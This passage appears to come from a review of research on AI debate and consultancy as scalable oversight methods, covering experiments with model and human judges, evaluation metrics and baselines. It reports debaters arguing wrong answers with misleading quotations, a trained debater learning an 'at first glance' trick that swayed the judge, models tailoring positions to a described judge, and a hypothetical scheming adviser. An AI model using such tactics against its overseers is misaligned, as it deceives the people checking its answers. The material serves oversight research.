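4. Another program looks for each quotation in the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and labels it verified or unverified.
5. Both copies write at the same time, so each can respond only to earlier rounds.
6. After three rounds, the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Its instructions are to trust only verified quotations. A model judge decides each debate twice, with the debaters in the opposite order the second time.

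The private notes did more than any other instruction to help GPT-4-Turbo win. Without separate advice for each round, debaters tended to repeat themselves, as GPT-4 had at NYU, instead of attacking the other side.

The most persistent problem was that debaters with the wrong answer conceded, some of them admitting mid-argument that the other answer was right. This makes debate look better than it is, as clumsy lying by human debaters does. Khan and colleagues therefore chose the instructions that won the most debates rather than those that made the judge most accurate. They also gave both debaters the same instructions, because telling one that its answer was wrong, or that it should deceive, made it concede more often, and because in real use nobody would know which debater to tell.

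Simultaneous turns also prevent debaters from gaining an advantage by speaking second. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested both simultaneous and sequential turns. In the sequential debates, the second speaker could answer the first within the same round and always had the last word. The judge clearly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models.

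Much of this procedure is still in use. In its 2026 experiments, the same group had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 write three simultaneous arguments of up to 100 words each, and again showed them to judges in both orders. Carro and colleagues added a rule that each debater must stick to one general position throughout, because they worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position and only word it differently.

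### One round, from instructions to verdict

Radhakrishnan's debates had a single round. One of the published examples shows how much can depend on a quotation. In the story, a man called Dan directs Blote, who wants a time machine, through the city in a flying "carrier". The question is whether Dan takes Blote to a time machine factory or to a prison, and the correct answer is the prison.

Claude 2 received the story and wrote 16 arguments for each answer. For each answer, the researchers kept the argument that a judge model rated most convincing.

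The debater arguing for the factory uses three quotations, all verified. Dan finds a listing for "Time, Incorporated" in a directory and says the company makes time machines as well as selling them. He then points out a flat roof, and Blote, on arrival, admires what he takes to be the "assembly area". The debater also falsely claims that nothing in the story suggests a prison.

The debater arguing for the prison quotes Dan saying "This is where they do time", just before the carrier passes through a barred door. That quotation should settle the matter, but the program labelled it unverified. The program required an exact match, so even a harmless copying mistake would make a quotation fail. The honest debater's only verified quotation shows Dan pointing at a building, which fits either answer.

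The judge sees the question, both answers and both arguments, along with a warning that the arguments may mislead. Its instructions break off just before naming the answer most likely to be correct, and the researchers compare the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" as the next word. In this example, the judge had to choose between a false case with three verified quotations and a true one whose best evidence carried a warning label. Radhakrishnan does not report the verdict. In a second round, the honest debater could have quoted the line again correctly and asked why a factory would have a barred door.

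### Anthropic's first results

Radhakrishnan left out the second round because, in earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had ignored their opponents and lost track of the argument over several rounds. Each debater therefore wrote only an opening statement and tried to anticipate objections without seeing its opponent's argument.

The team also trained the debaters and the judge. A debater's reward was the margin by which the judge preferred its answer, and its opponent lost the same amount. The judge learned from the correct answers to 1,586 questions. The table shows its accuracy on 500 other questions, and that of a "blind" judge that had the same training but saw no arguments.

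| Training steps | Judge with arguments (%) | Blind judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1 | 67.2 |
| 25 | 74.7 | 66.0 |
| 50 | 77.7 | 67.0 |

The judge's lead over the blind judge grew from about 6 points to about 11. The blind judge did much better than guessing, so the wording of the questions and answers must have contained clues to the correct answers.

Training made the debaters more persuasive, as did selecting the best of several arguments, and doing both helped more than doing either alone. But the judge was not noticeably more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, and its accuracy fell sharply when one debater was much stronger than the other.

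In early runs, before the team also began training the judge, the debater learned to open its case for the wrong answer by granting that the other answer might look right "at first glance", and then to say that a closer look favoured its own. The judge tended to favour arguments in this form. Training the judge at the same time solved the problem, but it required the correct answers. To deal with this, Radhakrishnan planned to train the judge on questions with known answers, stop training it, and then train debaters on a new subject. The update does not test that plan.

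Anthropic had also dropped the 2018 idea that a debate should narrow to one small dispute. Instead, the judge would read the whole transcript and could leave the debate undecided if neither side made a clear case. Radhakrishnan hoped this would limit the damage from obfuscated arguments.

### Khan and colleagues' experiment

Khan and colleagues ran three-round debates and trained neither the main debaters nor the judges. They made the debaters more persuasive with best-of-N sampling, in which the debater writes N versions of its argument. A scoring model without access to the story reads each version beside the same dummy reply, "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The version that makes the scoring model most confident in the debater's answer goes into the debate.

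In one example, the debater has to argue that a story's narrator distrusts a man called Gorb, who says he comes from another planet. One version of its argument quotes the narrator's suspicion of a swindle and his "Good-by, Mr. Gorb", and the scoring model gives the debater's answer a probability of 99.98%. Another version quotes the narrator's grudging appreciation of Gorb's cleverness and gets 95.4%, so the debater uses the first. This process doesn't require the correct answer at any step.

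The team also tried *critique-and-refine*. A critic that has read the story writes several criticisms of a draft, a scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises the draft. This worked less well than best-of-N. It also led to more concessions, because the critic sometimes asked for evidence that a debater with the wrong answer could not supply.

The main results come from GPT-4-Turbo debaters that chose from 16 versions of each argument. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

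| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 | about 89 |

The reading test's creators estimated the figure for people with the whole story, and it may be too low for these questions. Quanta Magazine compared the model judge's 76% with 54% in "debate-free tests", but 54% is the result for consultancy. A judge that knew only the question scored 48%, and one that had read the story scored 92.5%. Debate therefore closed about 63% of that gap, and consultancy about 13%.

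Debate's large lead depends on the judge having no other source of information and on a program guaranteeing that the quotations are genuine. Accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, because a debater could then invent a different story. It rose well above the usual level when they left only the quotations. In this task, the debaters' arguments helped the liar more than the honest side.

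Extra rounds did not help the model judges either. They were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after that. The model judges probably gained more from seeing the best evidence on both sides than from the debaters' rebuttals.

### The human judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people at $35 an hour and trained them on easier questions. They kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best. These criteria, unlike accuracy, can be applied without knowing the correct answers. In the main test, these judges made 953 decisions on 47 questions without learning whether they were right. The 60% result for people without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions.

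Debate's lead over consultancy was clear when judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) but less clear when they could question the debaters (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make debate judges more accurate, which is surprising because the NYU team had found questions useful. Khan and colleagues' debaters may already have supplied the context that NYU's judges had to ask for.

The judges were somewhat underconfident. In debates without questions, they were at least 75% sure in 65% of cases, and right in 94% of those. Combining up to six judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%.

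The researchers also read every transcript that led to a wrong verdict. In 67% of the failed debates, the honest debater chose poor quotations, often missing one that would have settled the question. In 26%, it did not properly answer its opponent. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. NYU's analysis of human debaters had found the same main causes.

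The judges' 88% accuracy is slightly higher than the 84% that NYU measured with human debaters, but the questions, judges and rules differed, so this does not show that GPT-4-Turbo argued better than NYU's students. NYU's GPT-4 debates are a more informative comparison, and in those, having an opponent made no difference to judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues' first trial with human judges used a version of GPT-4 without best-of-N selection of arguments, and debate already beat consultancy. Better instructions and rules may therefore explain more of the change since NYU's experiment than best-of-N does.

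### Better debaters and more accurate judges

The title of the study refers to a different comparison, among debaters of different strength. Khan and colleagues entered 20 in a tournament, using four models with various amounts of selection and revision. Opponents argued both sides of each of 291 questions, so neither benefited from having the easier answers. The researchers then calculated Elo ratings, which chess also uses. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win this share of their debates:

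1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

The rating scale was set so that Claude 2.1 with a single version of each argument had a rating of 0. GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 versions had a rating of 141, so it should win about 69% of debates between them. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo choosing from 16 versions beat the same model limited to one version 77% of the time.

Each debater also received separate ratings for arguing correct and incorrect answers. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings. It matters most when a debater faces a copy of itself, because the two are equally skilled and differ only in the answers they defend. By the same formula, a debater rated 100 points higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones should lead the judge to the truth 64% of the time, and a 200-point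 gap should raise this to 76%. On 400 other questions, judges were more accurate when two copies of a higher-rated debater argued. The trend also held for judge models other than the one used to select the arguments.

One reason could be that, as in the pixel game of 2018, the correct answer usually has more good evidence. A weak debater overlooks much of it, so improving both debaters helps the honest one more. The dishonest one also gets better at finding misleading passages, but there are fewer of them, and its opponent can quote the text that follows them. The error analysis fits this explanation, since missed quotations were the main cause of wrong verdicts.

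In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive advisers made judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that chat models already argue well for correct answers and badly for wrong ones, so selecting for persuasiveness has more room to improve arguments for wrong answers. In consultancy, no opponent rebuts those arguments.

Part of the trend in debates may reflect competence. The choice of model affected a debater's rating more than selection did. Stronger debaters used longer and more accurate quotations, while weaker ones invented more, so judges of stronger debaters saw more of the story's actual text. This can't fully explain the difference between debate and consultancy, because accuracy in consultancy fell as advisers improved.

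The evidence from human judges is more limited. They were less accurate with the weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, than in any trial with GPT-4 models. But the results for these two were almost the same even though their ratings were 79 and −60, so ratings based on model judges may not predict what persuades people. Among the GPT-4 models, human accuracy stayed between 86% and 92% in trials with different questions and amounts of selection, and more selection did not clearly help.

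### Why selection is not training

Debate is supposed to work as a training method, but best-of-N only partly imitates training because it picks among arguments that the model would have written anyway. If a deceptive trick appears in one argument out of 10,000, the chance that it appears among 16 is about 0.16%, so best-of-16 will almost never use it. Training can reinforce the trick whenever it wins, until the model uses it in every debate. The result for persuasive debaters therefore holds under mild pressure to win but may not hold under strong pressure.

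Radhakrishnan's update gives some reason for doubt. Training made the debaters more persuasive without clearly making the judge more accurate, and it produced the "at first glance" trick. The experiment was small and had no rebuttals, so it doesn't refute Khan and colleagues' finding, but training could have the same effect in longer debates.

Best-of-N also leaves the model's existing tendencies mostly unchanged. The companies that built Khan and colleagues' debaters had trained them to be honest, and the researchers had to work hard to stop the debaters from conceding. The researchers warn that debate may not work with models that tend to deceive.

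### What model judges get wrong

Khan and colleagues found four biases in their model judges. The judges preferred longer arguments, even when these were worse. They favoured answers in certain positions, so swapping A and B could change the verdict. They were overconfident, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes gave more than 98% confidence to its verdict both before and after a swap reversed it. They also tended to accept the debaters' claims, including quotations that the program had labelled unverified.

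The word limits counter the judge's preference for length, and judging each debate in both orders balances out the effect of position. More explicit instructions made the judge take the labels on quotations into account. The researchers tested this by relabelling one side's genuine quotations as unverified. This hardly changed the judge's accuracy under the first instructions, but under the new ones the judge turned against whichever side had lost its labels. The judge remained overconfident despite these changes.

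Taking the majority of three verdicts raised GPT-4-Turbo's overall accuracy as a judge by about 4 percentage points, and showing the model four earlier debates with the correct answers added about 6. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on the correct answers to human debates also improved its accuracy, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning lowered it. In consultancy, majority voting slightly lowered accuracy. Voting reduces random errors, but it can't correct a judge that a dishonest adviser misleads every time.

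These remedies address biases that the researchers noticed. A debater trained to win could find others, and nobody would know to correct for them.

### Arguing against its own beliefs

In all these experiments, the "dishonest" debater was the one with the wrong answer. But a model that believes the wrong answer isn't lying when it defends that answer. In 2025, Carro and Mester's team therefore tested whether a model argues better for what it believes.

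The researchers used moral dilemmas and questions without agreed answers, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Each of four models answered each question five times, and the researchers treated each model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped questions on which any model's answer changed with the wording, which left 145 of the 300. The models then debated both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

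All four models won more often when they argued for their own beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But when another model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it found those *against* the debater's beliefs clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

The judge's own opinions could explain both results. In simultaneous debates, it chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. Chat models learn from similar material and may often agree on moral questions, so a debater that argued for its own belief was probably also arguing for the judge's, and could win with a worse argument. Because the questions had no correct answers, the study can't show whether debates are more truthful when debaters argue for what they believe.

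In another part of the study, the models could choose a side after reading a description of the judge. For example, a model that put duty above revenge was told that the judge was vindictive and sympathetic to vigilantes. The models often abandoned their own view to suit the judge, but rarely abandoned it without a description. Debaters that pick their own answers may therefore pick ones they expect the judge to favor.

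### How models compare with human debaters

Models were already competitive with people in 2024. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating? (2024)* tested Agent4Debate, a system in which several model agents prepared one side's case together, against ten human debaters. With the best models available at the time, it ranked level with or above the human debaters in both human judging and automatic scoring. The human debaters spoke their arguments aloud and rarely cited sources, which lowered their automatic scores.

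In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five people rated each anonymous transcript. The model won 51.2% of the debates and came sixth among the 21 debaters. Raters generally preferred its presentation, including its clarity and confidence, but on most measures of substance, such as evidence and originality, they rated it about equal to people. Llama 3.1 was released in 2024, and models have improved a great deal since.

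Newer models did better in a different kind of contest, persuading people in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change participants' views on British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000 on top of their pay. They moved participants' opinions by 8.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more.

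The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the human debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its conversations contained about 12 factual claims, down from about 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it and studied its replies.

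Across the study's conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no correlation (0.05) with how often that partner's claims were inaccurate.

A judge who can't spot false claims needs someone to point them out, but Hackenburg and colleagues' participants heard only one side. Their study is therefore more informative about the danger of a lone persuasive adviser than about debate. When two copies of a model debate, both can produce claims at the same rate, so this ability helps the judge only if it favours the side with the truth. A word limit also matters, because without one a debater could make far more claims than its opponent has room to refute, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that the sheer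 number would persuade many people.

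## Since 2023: what debate has to be compared with

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the model judge was 28 percentage points more accurate with debate than with the question alone, but only 22 points more accurate than with a lone adviser. Whether debate looks useful depends on what it is compared with, and researchers have disagreed about which comparison to use since 2023.

### What each comparison isolates

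| Comparison | What the judge gets | What debate's lead over it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The question | Everything the debaters supply, including evidence |
| Proposed answer only | The question and a stronger model's answer | The arguments about that answer |
| Assigned consultancy | One adviser's case for a randomly assigned answer | Hearing the other side, and rebuttal |
| Open consultancy | One adviser's case for the answer it has chosen | Adding an opponent or critic to a model that says what it likes |
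| Double consultancy | Two separate cases for opposite answers | Rebuttal alone |

When the judge can't see the story, beating direct answering is weak evidence for debate, because almost any genuine quotation would help. The comparison is demanding when the judge and the debaters see the same material. A developer has no reason to run a debate if the judge does no better with it than without it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, say that a large lead over direct answering would be strong evidence for debate, but they did not find one. They also suspect that the comparison is slightly unfair to debate, since developers train chat models to answer questions and rarely to judge debates.

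In programming, direct answering means writing the program, which is harder than checking one. The stronger models that Elasky and colleagues tested solved 60% to 74% of problems but judged solutions correctly 76% to 91% of the time. A judge shown the problem and a proposed solution, but no arguments, is closer to an ordinary AI rater than a model answering directly. Without this condition, researchers may credit the arguments with a gain that came from reading a stronger model's answer. Elasky and Nakasako concluded that all of the gain over direct answering in their first experiments came from the answers.

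Consultancy lacks two features of debate: a case for the other answer and a chance for each side to reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) separates their effects with double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither adviser has seen the other's. This closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate.

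They also tried *ensembled consultancy*, in which the judge rates the two cases separately and the researchers average the ratings. Suppose the judge gives the right answer an 80% chance after hearing the case for it, and a 30% chance after hearing the case for the wrong answer. In ordinary consultancy, this judge believes every adviser, so it is right half the time if half the advisers are wrong. When the ratings are averaged, the right answer gets 55% and wins. Averaging corrects for a judge who is too trusting, which model judges often are. Before extra training, Arnesen and colleagues' judge agreed with the adviser 72% of the time. If half the advisers are wrong, a judge who agrees that often can be right at most 78% of the time, even if it accepts every correct case.

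Elasky's team used two advisers to test whether debate does better only because it uses more computing power. Each adviser proposed and defended its own solution to a programming problem. Adding the second adviser made no significant difference with one pair of models and made the judge worse with another, so extra computing power alone did not explain debate's lead in this experiment.

### The dispute over consultancy

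The NYU study and the study by Khan and colleagues both compared debate with assigned consultancy. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, objected that this is a weak baseline, because nobody who wanted an answer from an AI would tell it to defend one picked at random. Kenton and Siegel's team also used assigned consultancy, and they agree that it is probably easy to beat.

Roger proposed letting the adviser pick its answer and rewarding it for convincing the judge. After training, the developer takes the adviser's answer. This could work even if the adviser is scheming. Suppose the best case for the true answer would leave the judge 70% convinced and the best case for the false one 60%. An adviser trained to be as convincing as possible will then argue for the truth, because doing so gets more reward. Under assigned consultancy, the same judge would believe whichever case it heard and be right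 half the time.

Open consultancy could even beat debate. If the judge's impressions vary randomly by 30 points or so from one argument to the next, the verdict in a single debate is nearly random. An adviser that can't predict this variation does best by always choosing the answer that is more convincing on average, which in this example is the true one. Roger calls the assumptions about random variation "somewhat unrealistic". An adviser that chooses its answer can also work through a long calculation before choosing, whereas one with an assigned answer might find that the calculation refutes it.

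One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments commented on the post that they had never meant assigned consultancy for practical use. Michael and colleagues had designed it as a worst case of RLHF, in which training has produced a model that misleads its raters. Assigning false answers lets experimenters study this deception before it arises by itself. The even split between true and false answers also gives debate and consultancy the same 50% baseline, so any accuracy above that reflects what the judge learned from the arguments.

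The commenter thought open consultancy should be compared with *open debate*, in which the first debater also chooses its answer. Kenton and Siegel's version assigns the opponent the other answer. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with the proposer, so it never has to argue for something it rates as false. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments complained that this was no longer an adversarial test and "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning a rater with extra help.

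Akbir Khan, who led the study of persuasive debaters, disputed Roger's assumption that the truth is more convincing. A model can write plausible proofs that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one alone. In a debate, the judge has to compare the two and choose one, so an argument's persuasiveness depends on whether anyone answers it. When the false case is more convincing, a scheming adviser that can choose its answer will always argue for the false one, while an adviser with an assigned answer will still defend the truth half the time. Roger replied that in such cases one should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI, but a developer may not know which questions these are. Roger conceded that debate will probably work better for very capable systems, and said that only experiments can show when the difference begins to matter.

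Assigned consultancy shows whether an opponent protects the judge from an adviser who is lying, provided the adviser can lie well. The NYU group used it partly to check this in the pilots with non-programmers. Open consultancy is closer to present practice. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, a person deciding whether to accept a model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy, and the model has not been told to argue for a wrong answer half the time. A study that reports only assigned consultancy can't show that debate would improve on present practice.

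### One judge, two scores

Suppose a judge believes everything an adviser says. Under assigned consultancy, where the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, this judge is right 50% of the time. If the adviser instead chooses which answer to argue for and is right 90% of the time, the same judge, still believing everything, is also right 90% of the time. The 84% accuracy from NYU's human debates is 34 points better than the first result and 6 points worse than the second.

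The same thing happens with a judge who has some skill. Imagine one who accepts 95% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice:

- assigned consultancy: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%;
- open consultancy, adviser right 90% of the time: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%.

The second score mostly reflects the adviser's own accuracy. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, a judge who always agreed with the adviser would have scored 88% on questions about a hidden text, 84% on text questions that the judge could see in full and 71% on questions with images, because the adviser chose the correct answer that often.

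Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this strategy "OpenTrust" and note that it would beat every oversight method on judge accuracy, even though it provides no oversight. It would catch none of the wrong answers that oversight is meant to catch.

### When most answers are correct

If 75 of a model's 100 answers are correct, a judge who accepts them all is right 75 times. A judge who accepts 60 of the correct answers and rejects 15 of the wrong ones is also right 75 times, but only this second judge can partly tell correct answers from wrong ones.

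*Macro-F1* distinguishes these judges. It starts with precision, *P*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, *R*, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. F1 combines them as

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The same calculation for wrong answers uses the judge's rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. For the judge who accepts everything, *P* is 0.75 and *R* is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.86 for correct answers. The F1 for wrong answers is 0 because the judge rejects none of them, so macro-F1 is 0.43.

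The *Matthews correlation coefficient* is the correlation between verdict and truth. If a judge accepts *a* correct and *b* wrong answers, and rejects *c* correct and *d* wrong ones, it equals

(*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for a judge who is always wrong. The formula is undefined for a judge who always gives the same verdict, and researchers usually score such a judge as 0.

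| Judge, with 75 of 100 answers correct | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 75% | 0.43 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0.47 | 0 |
| Accepts 60 correct and 10 wrong answers | 75% | 0.69 | 0.38 |

Macro-F1 still depends on how often a judge accepts answers, even if the judge can't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. If half the answers are correct, for example, a judge who accepts 50% of them at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50, one who accepts 90% at random has 0.40, and one who accepts them all scores even lower. The commenter who had objected to the agreeable critic worried that this could favour debate, because judges tend to agree with a lone adviser.

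In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal checked their results against this criticism in two ways. On the programming problems, debate led consultancy by 14 points of macro-F1, while random judges with the same acceptance rates would have produced a difference of only about 1 point. They also calculated *Youden's J*, the share of correct answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts, which is zero for any random judge. By this measure, debate kept its lead in all five combinations of models and tasks where it had helped. Debate also led by 7.6 points in plain accuracy on the programming problems, so the choice of measure affects the size of the gain but not its direction.

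### Does telling the truth pay?

All these measures assess the judge. Pallavi Sudhir's team wanted to know what the judge's verdicts would reward in training. Their *agent score difference* compares two situations:

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after the AI has argued for that one. The two need not add up to 1, because they come from different conversations. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their logarithms is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29 using natural logarithms. The judge believes the AI both times and so is only 50% accurate under assigned consultancy, but the AI still gets a higher reward for arguing for the true answer. Roger expects open consultancy to work in this situation.

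Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero, as it should be for a method that gives the AI no reason to be honest. In a simultaneous debate between identical debaters, the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater is scored, so the measure depends only on how confident the judge is in the true answer. Researchers can also calculate the measure for a judge who hears no arguments, where the AI scores highest by saying what the judge already believes.

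Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had no calculator, but some of the stronger models arguing before it did. Debate gave the truth the largest advantage. Showing the judge a single argument it could not question, which the researchers used as a simple model of RLHF, worked no better than letting it decide alone. Consultancy, in which the judge could question the adviser, did even worse, which suggests that the questioning made the judge easier to manipulate.

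The experiment was small and used only one judge. Like assigned consultancy, the measure relies on models lying convincingly when told to. If they lie badly, it may overstate the reward for honesty. An average can also hide questions on which lying is rewarded more than honesty, and training could teach a model to lie on exactly those questions.

### Bad labels, easy tasks and small samples

When the answer key is wrong, correct verdicts are scored as mistakes. Elasky and Nakasako found broken tests in 171 of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench and ambiguous instructions in 208. The debates helped to expose the faulty tasks, because disagreements between the models often resulted from an unclear instruction. Repairing the collection raised the judges' accuracy by 20 to 25 points. Random errors in the key also make differences between methods look smaller. Suppose judges are right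 90% of the time with debate and 80% without it, but 15% of the answers in the key are wrong. Their measured accuracy is then 78% with debate and 71% without it, so a gain of 10 points looks like 7.

Debate adds little on tasks the judge can already handle. Elasky's team showed this by giving the same programming transcripts to a stronger judge, equal in size to the debaters. Macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 under open consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 under debate, so debate's lead fell from 14 points to 3.

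Unhelpful instructions can also weaken a comparison. The researchers originally told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and test the solution independently. When they removed these instructions, which had made the judge worse at assessing a lone adviser, consultancy improved to 0.77 and debate's lead fell by about half, to 7 points.

Finally, a study that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. In the first NYU pilot with non-programmers, for example, the judges made only two errors, both in debates. If debate and consultancy were equally good, two errors among 20 independent sessions would still both fall under the same method 47% of the time. These sessions were not independent, since both errors concerned the same program. A study would need roughly 1,400 separate questions for each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 80% and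 84% accuracy.

Testing both methods on the same questions and proposed answers reduces the number of questions needed, and Elasky and colleagues did this with nearly 1,000 programming problems. Two pairs of models showed no benefit from debate, but the researchers calculated that, even with that many problems, they could have missed a gain of 3 points with one pair and nearly 5 points with the other. They therefore concluded only that any gain was probably smaller than these amounts.

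## Since 2024: debates before a weaker judge who sees the same material

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind added tasks with an ability gap, in which a weaker model judges the same material that the debaters see. Hiding a text from the judge tests only one way in which future AI systems may surpass people, and the team wanted to cover others, such as mathematical and logical reasoning. They also had two doubts about the hidden-story task. Extra rounds hadn't helped Khan and colleagues' model judges, so pointing out flaws in an opponent's argument may not matter much in that task. And human supervisors can't count on having a program that verifies every quotation.

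Khan and colleagues had already tried a few tasks of this kind. Debate did no better than direct answering, but the judge and the debaters were the same model, so the judge was no weaker than the debaters.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and advisers. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, a small open model and the weakest of the four. The team turned existing question sets into nine tasks with two possible answers per question, and sampled 128 questions for each task.

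| Task | Questions | Hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Comprehension of long stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA with explanations | Very hard science questions | An expert's explanation of the answer |
| GPQA | The same science questions | Nothing |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods | Nothing |
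| PrOntoQA | Logic exercises about invented facts | Nothing |
| GSM8K | School mathematics, answered with short programs | Nothing |
| MMMU | University-level questions with images | Nothing |

The logic exercises come closest to the original idea of debate. Each is a question about whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises, such as "Fae is a cat". The right answer is a correct chain of reasoning, and the wrong one is the same chain with "is" and "is not" swapped. Anyone who compares each step with the premises can find the error.

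Debates had three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn, and both debaters wrote at the same time. Each debater wrote four versions of every argument, and Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive.

### Debate against direct answering

Khan and colleagues' result for hidden stories also held for the other hidden texts. Three of the four judges were more accurate with debate than with an assigned adviser or with the question alone. The fourth, Gemma 7B, did no better with debate than with the question alone. Every judge did best when it read the text itself.

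When nothing was hidden, debate still beat assigned consultancy, which is a weak baseline. The comparison with direct answering was much less favourable:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, text hidden | Debate compared with direct answering, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
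| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative judges, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn anything from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as strong as the debaters. Of the two informative judges, one showed a small gain and the other showed no clear gain. Even the small gain could be luck. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges, at least one of four independent tests would still give a p-value of 0.037 or lower about 14% of the time.

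Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so on questions with images the judge was again as strong as the debaters. Consultancy did clearly worse than the other methods. Debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11).

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) also used questions about images, but with a "blind" judge that has to rely on the debaters' descriptions. This brings back the information gap, and the judge has less protection than in the hidden-story experiments. A program can check whether a sentence occurs in a story, but a fluent model can mislead the judge by describing something that isn't in the picture. The paper lists this risk as a limitation and suggests giving the judge a partial view of the image.

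### When the debater picks its answer

For the open versions, Kenton and colleagues reused sessions they had already run. They treated the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gives on its own as its choice, and selected the sessions in which it had argued for that answer.

Judges accepted an open adviser's answer about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Training on these verdicts would therefore reinforce the adviser's existing mistakes. In open debate, where an opponent argued for the other answer, judges were much better at noticing when the first debater was wrong, but somewhat worse at recognising when it was right.

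This tradeoff can lower overall accuracy. On text-only questions where the judge saw all the material, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct answer 84% of the time, so losing one percentage point of accuracy on the questions it got right cancels a gain of about five points on those it got wrong. On these questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with open debate and open consultancy, and weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy. But a developer who wants to avoid rewarding errors may still prefer debate, because judges catch more errors with it.

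### Judges that miss a correct rebuttal

In the hidden-story experiments, judges mostly went wrong because the honest debater had missed a key quotation. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates, on logic and on common falsehoods, in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge itself had made a logical error. Often the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to act on it.

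The 12 failures on common falsehoods were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. Two resulted from poor arguments by the honest debater, two from an inattentive judge and one from a logical error. The last required outside information to settle.

A debate about logic can narrow to a single step only if the judge can reliably check that step. Here the judge couldn't always do that, even though it was the same model as the debaters.

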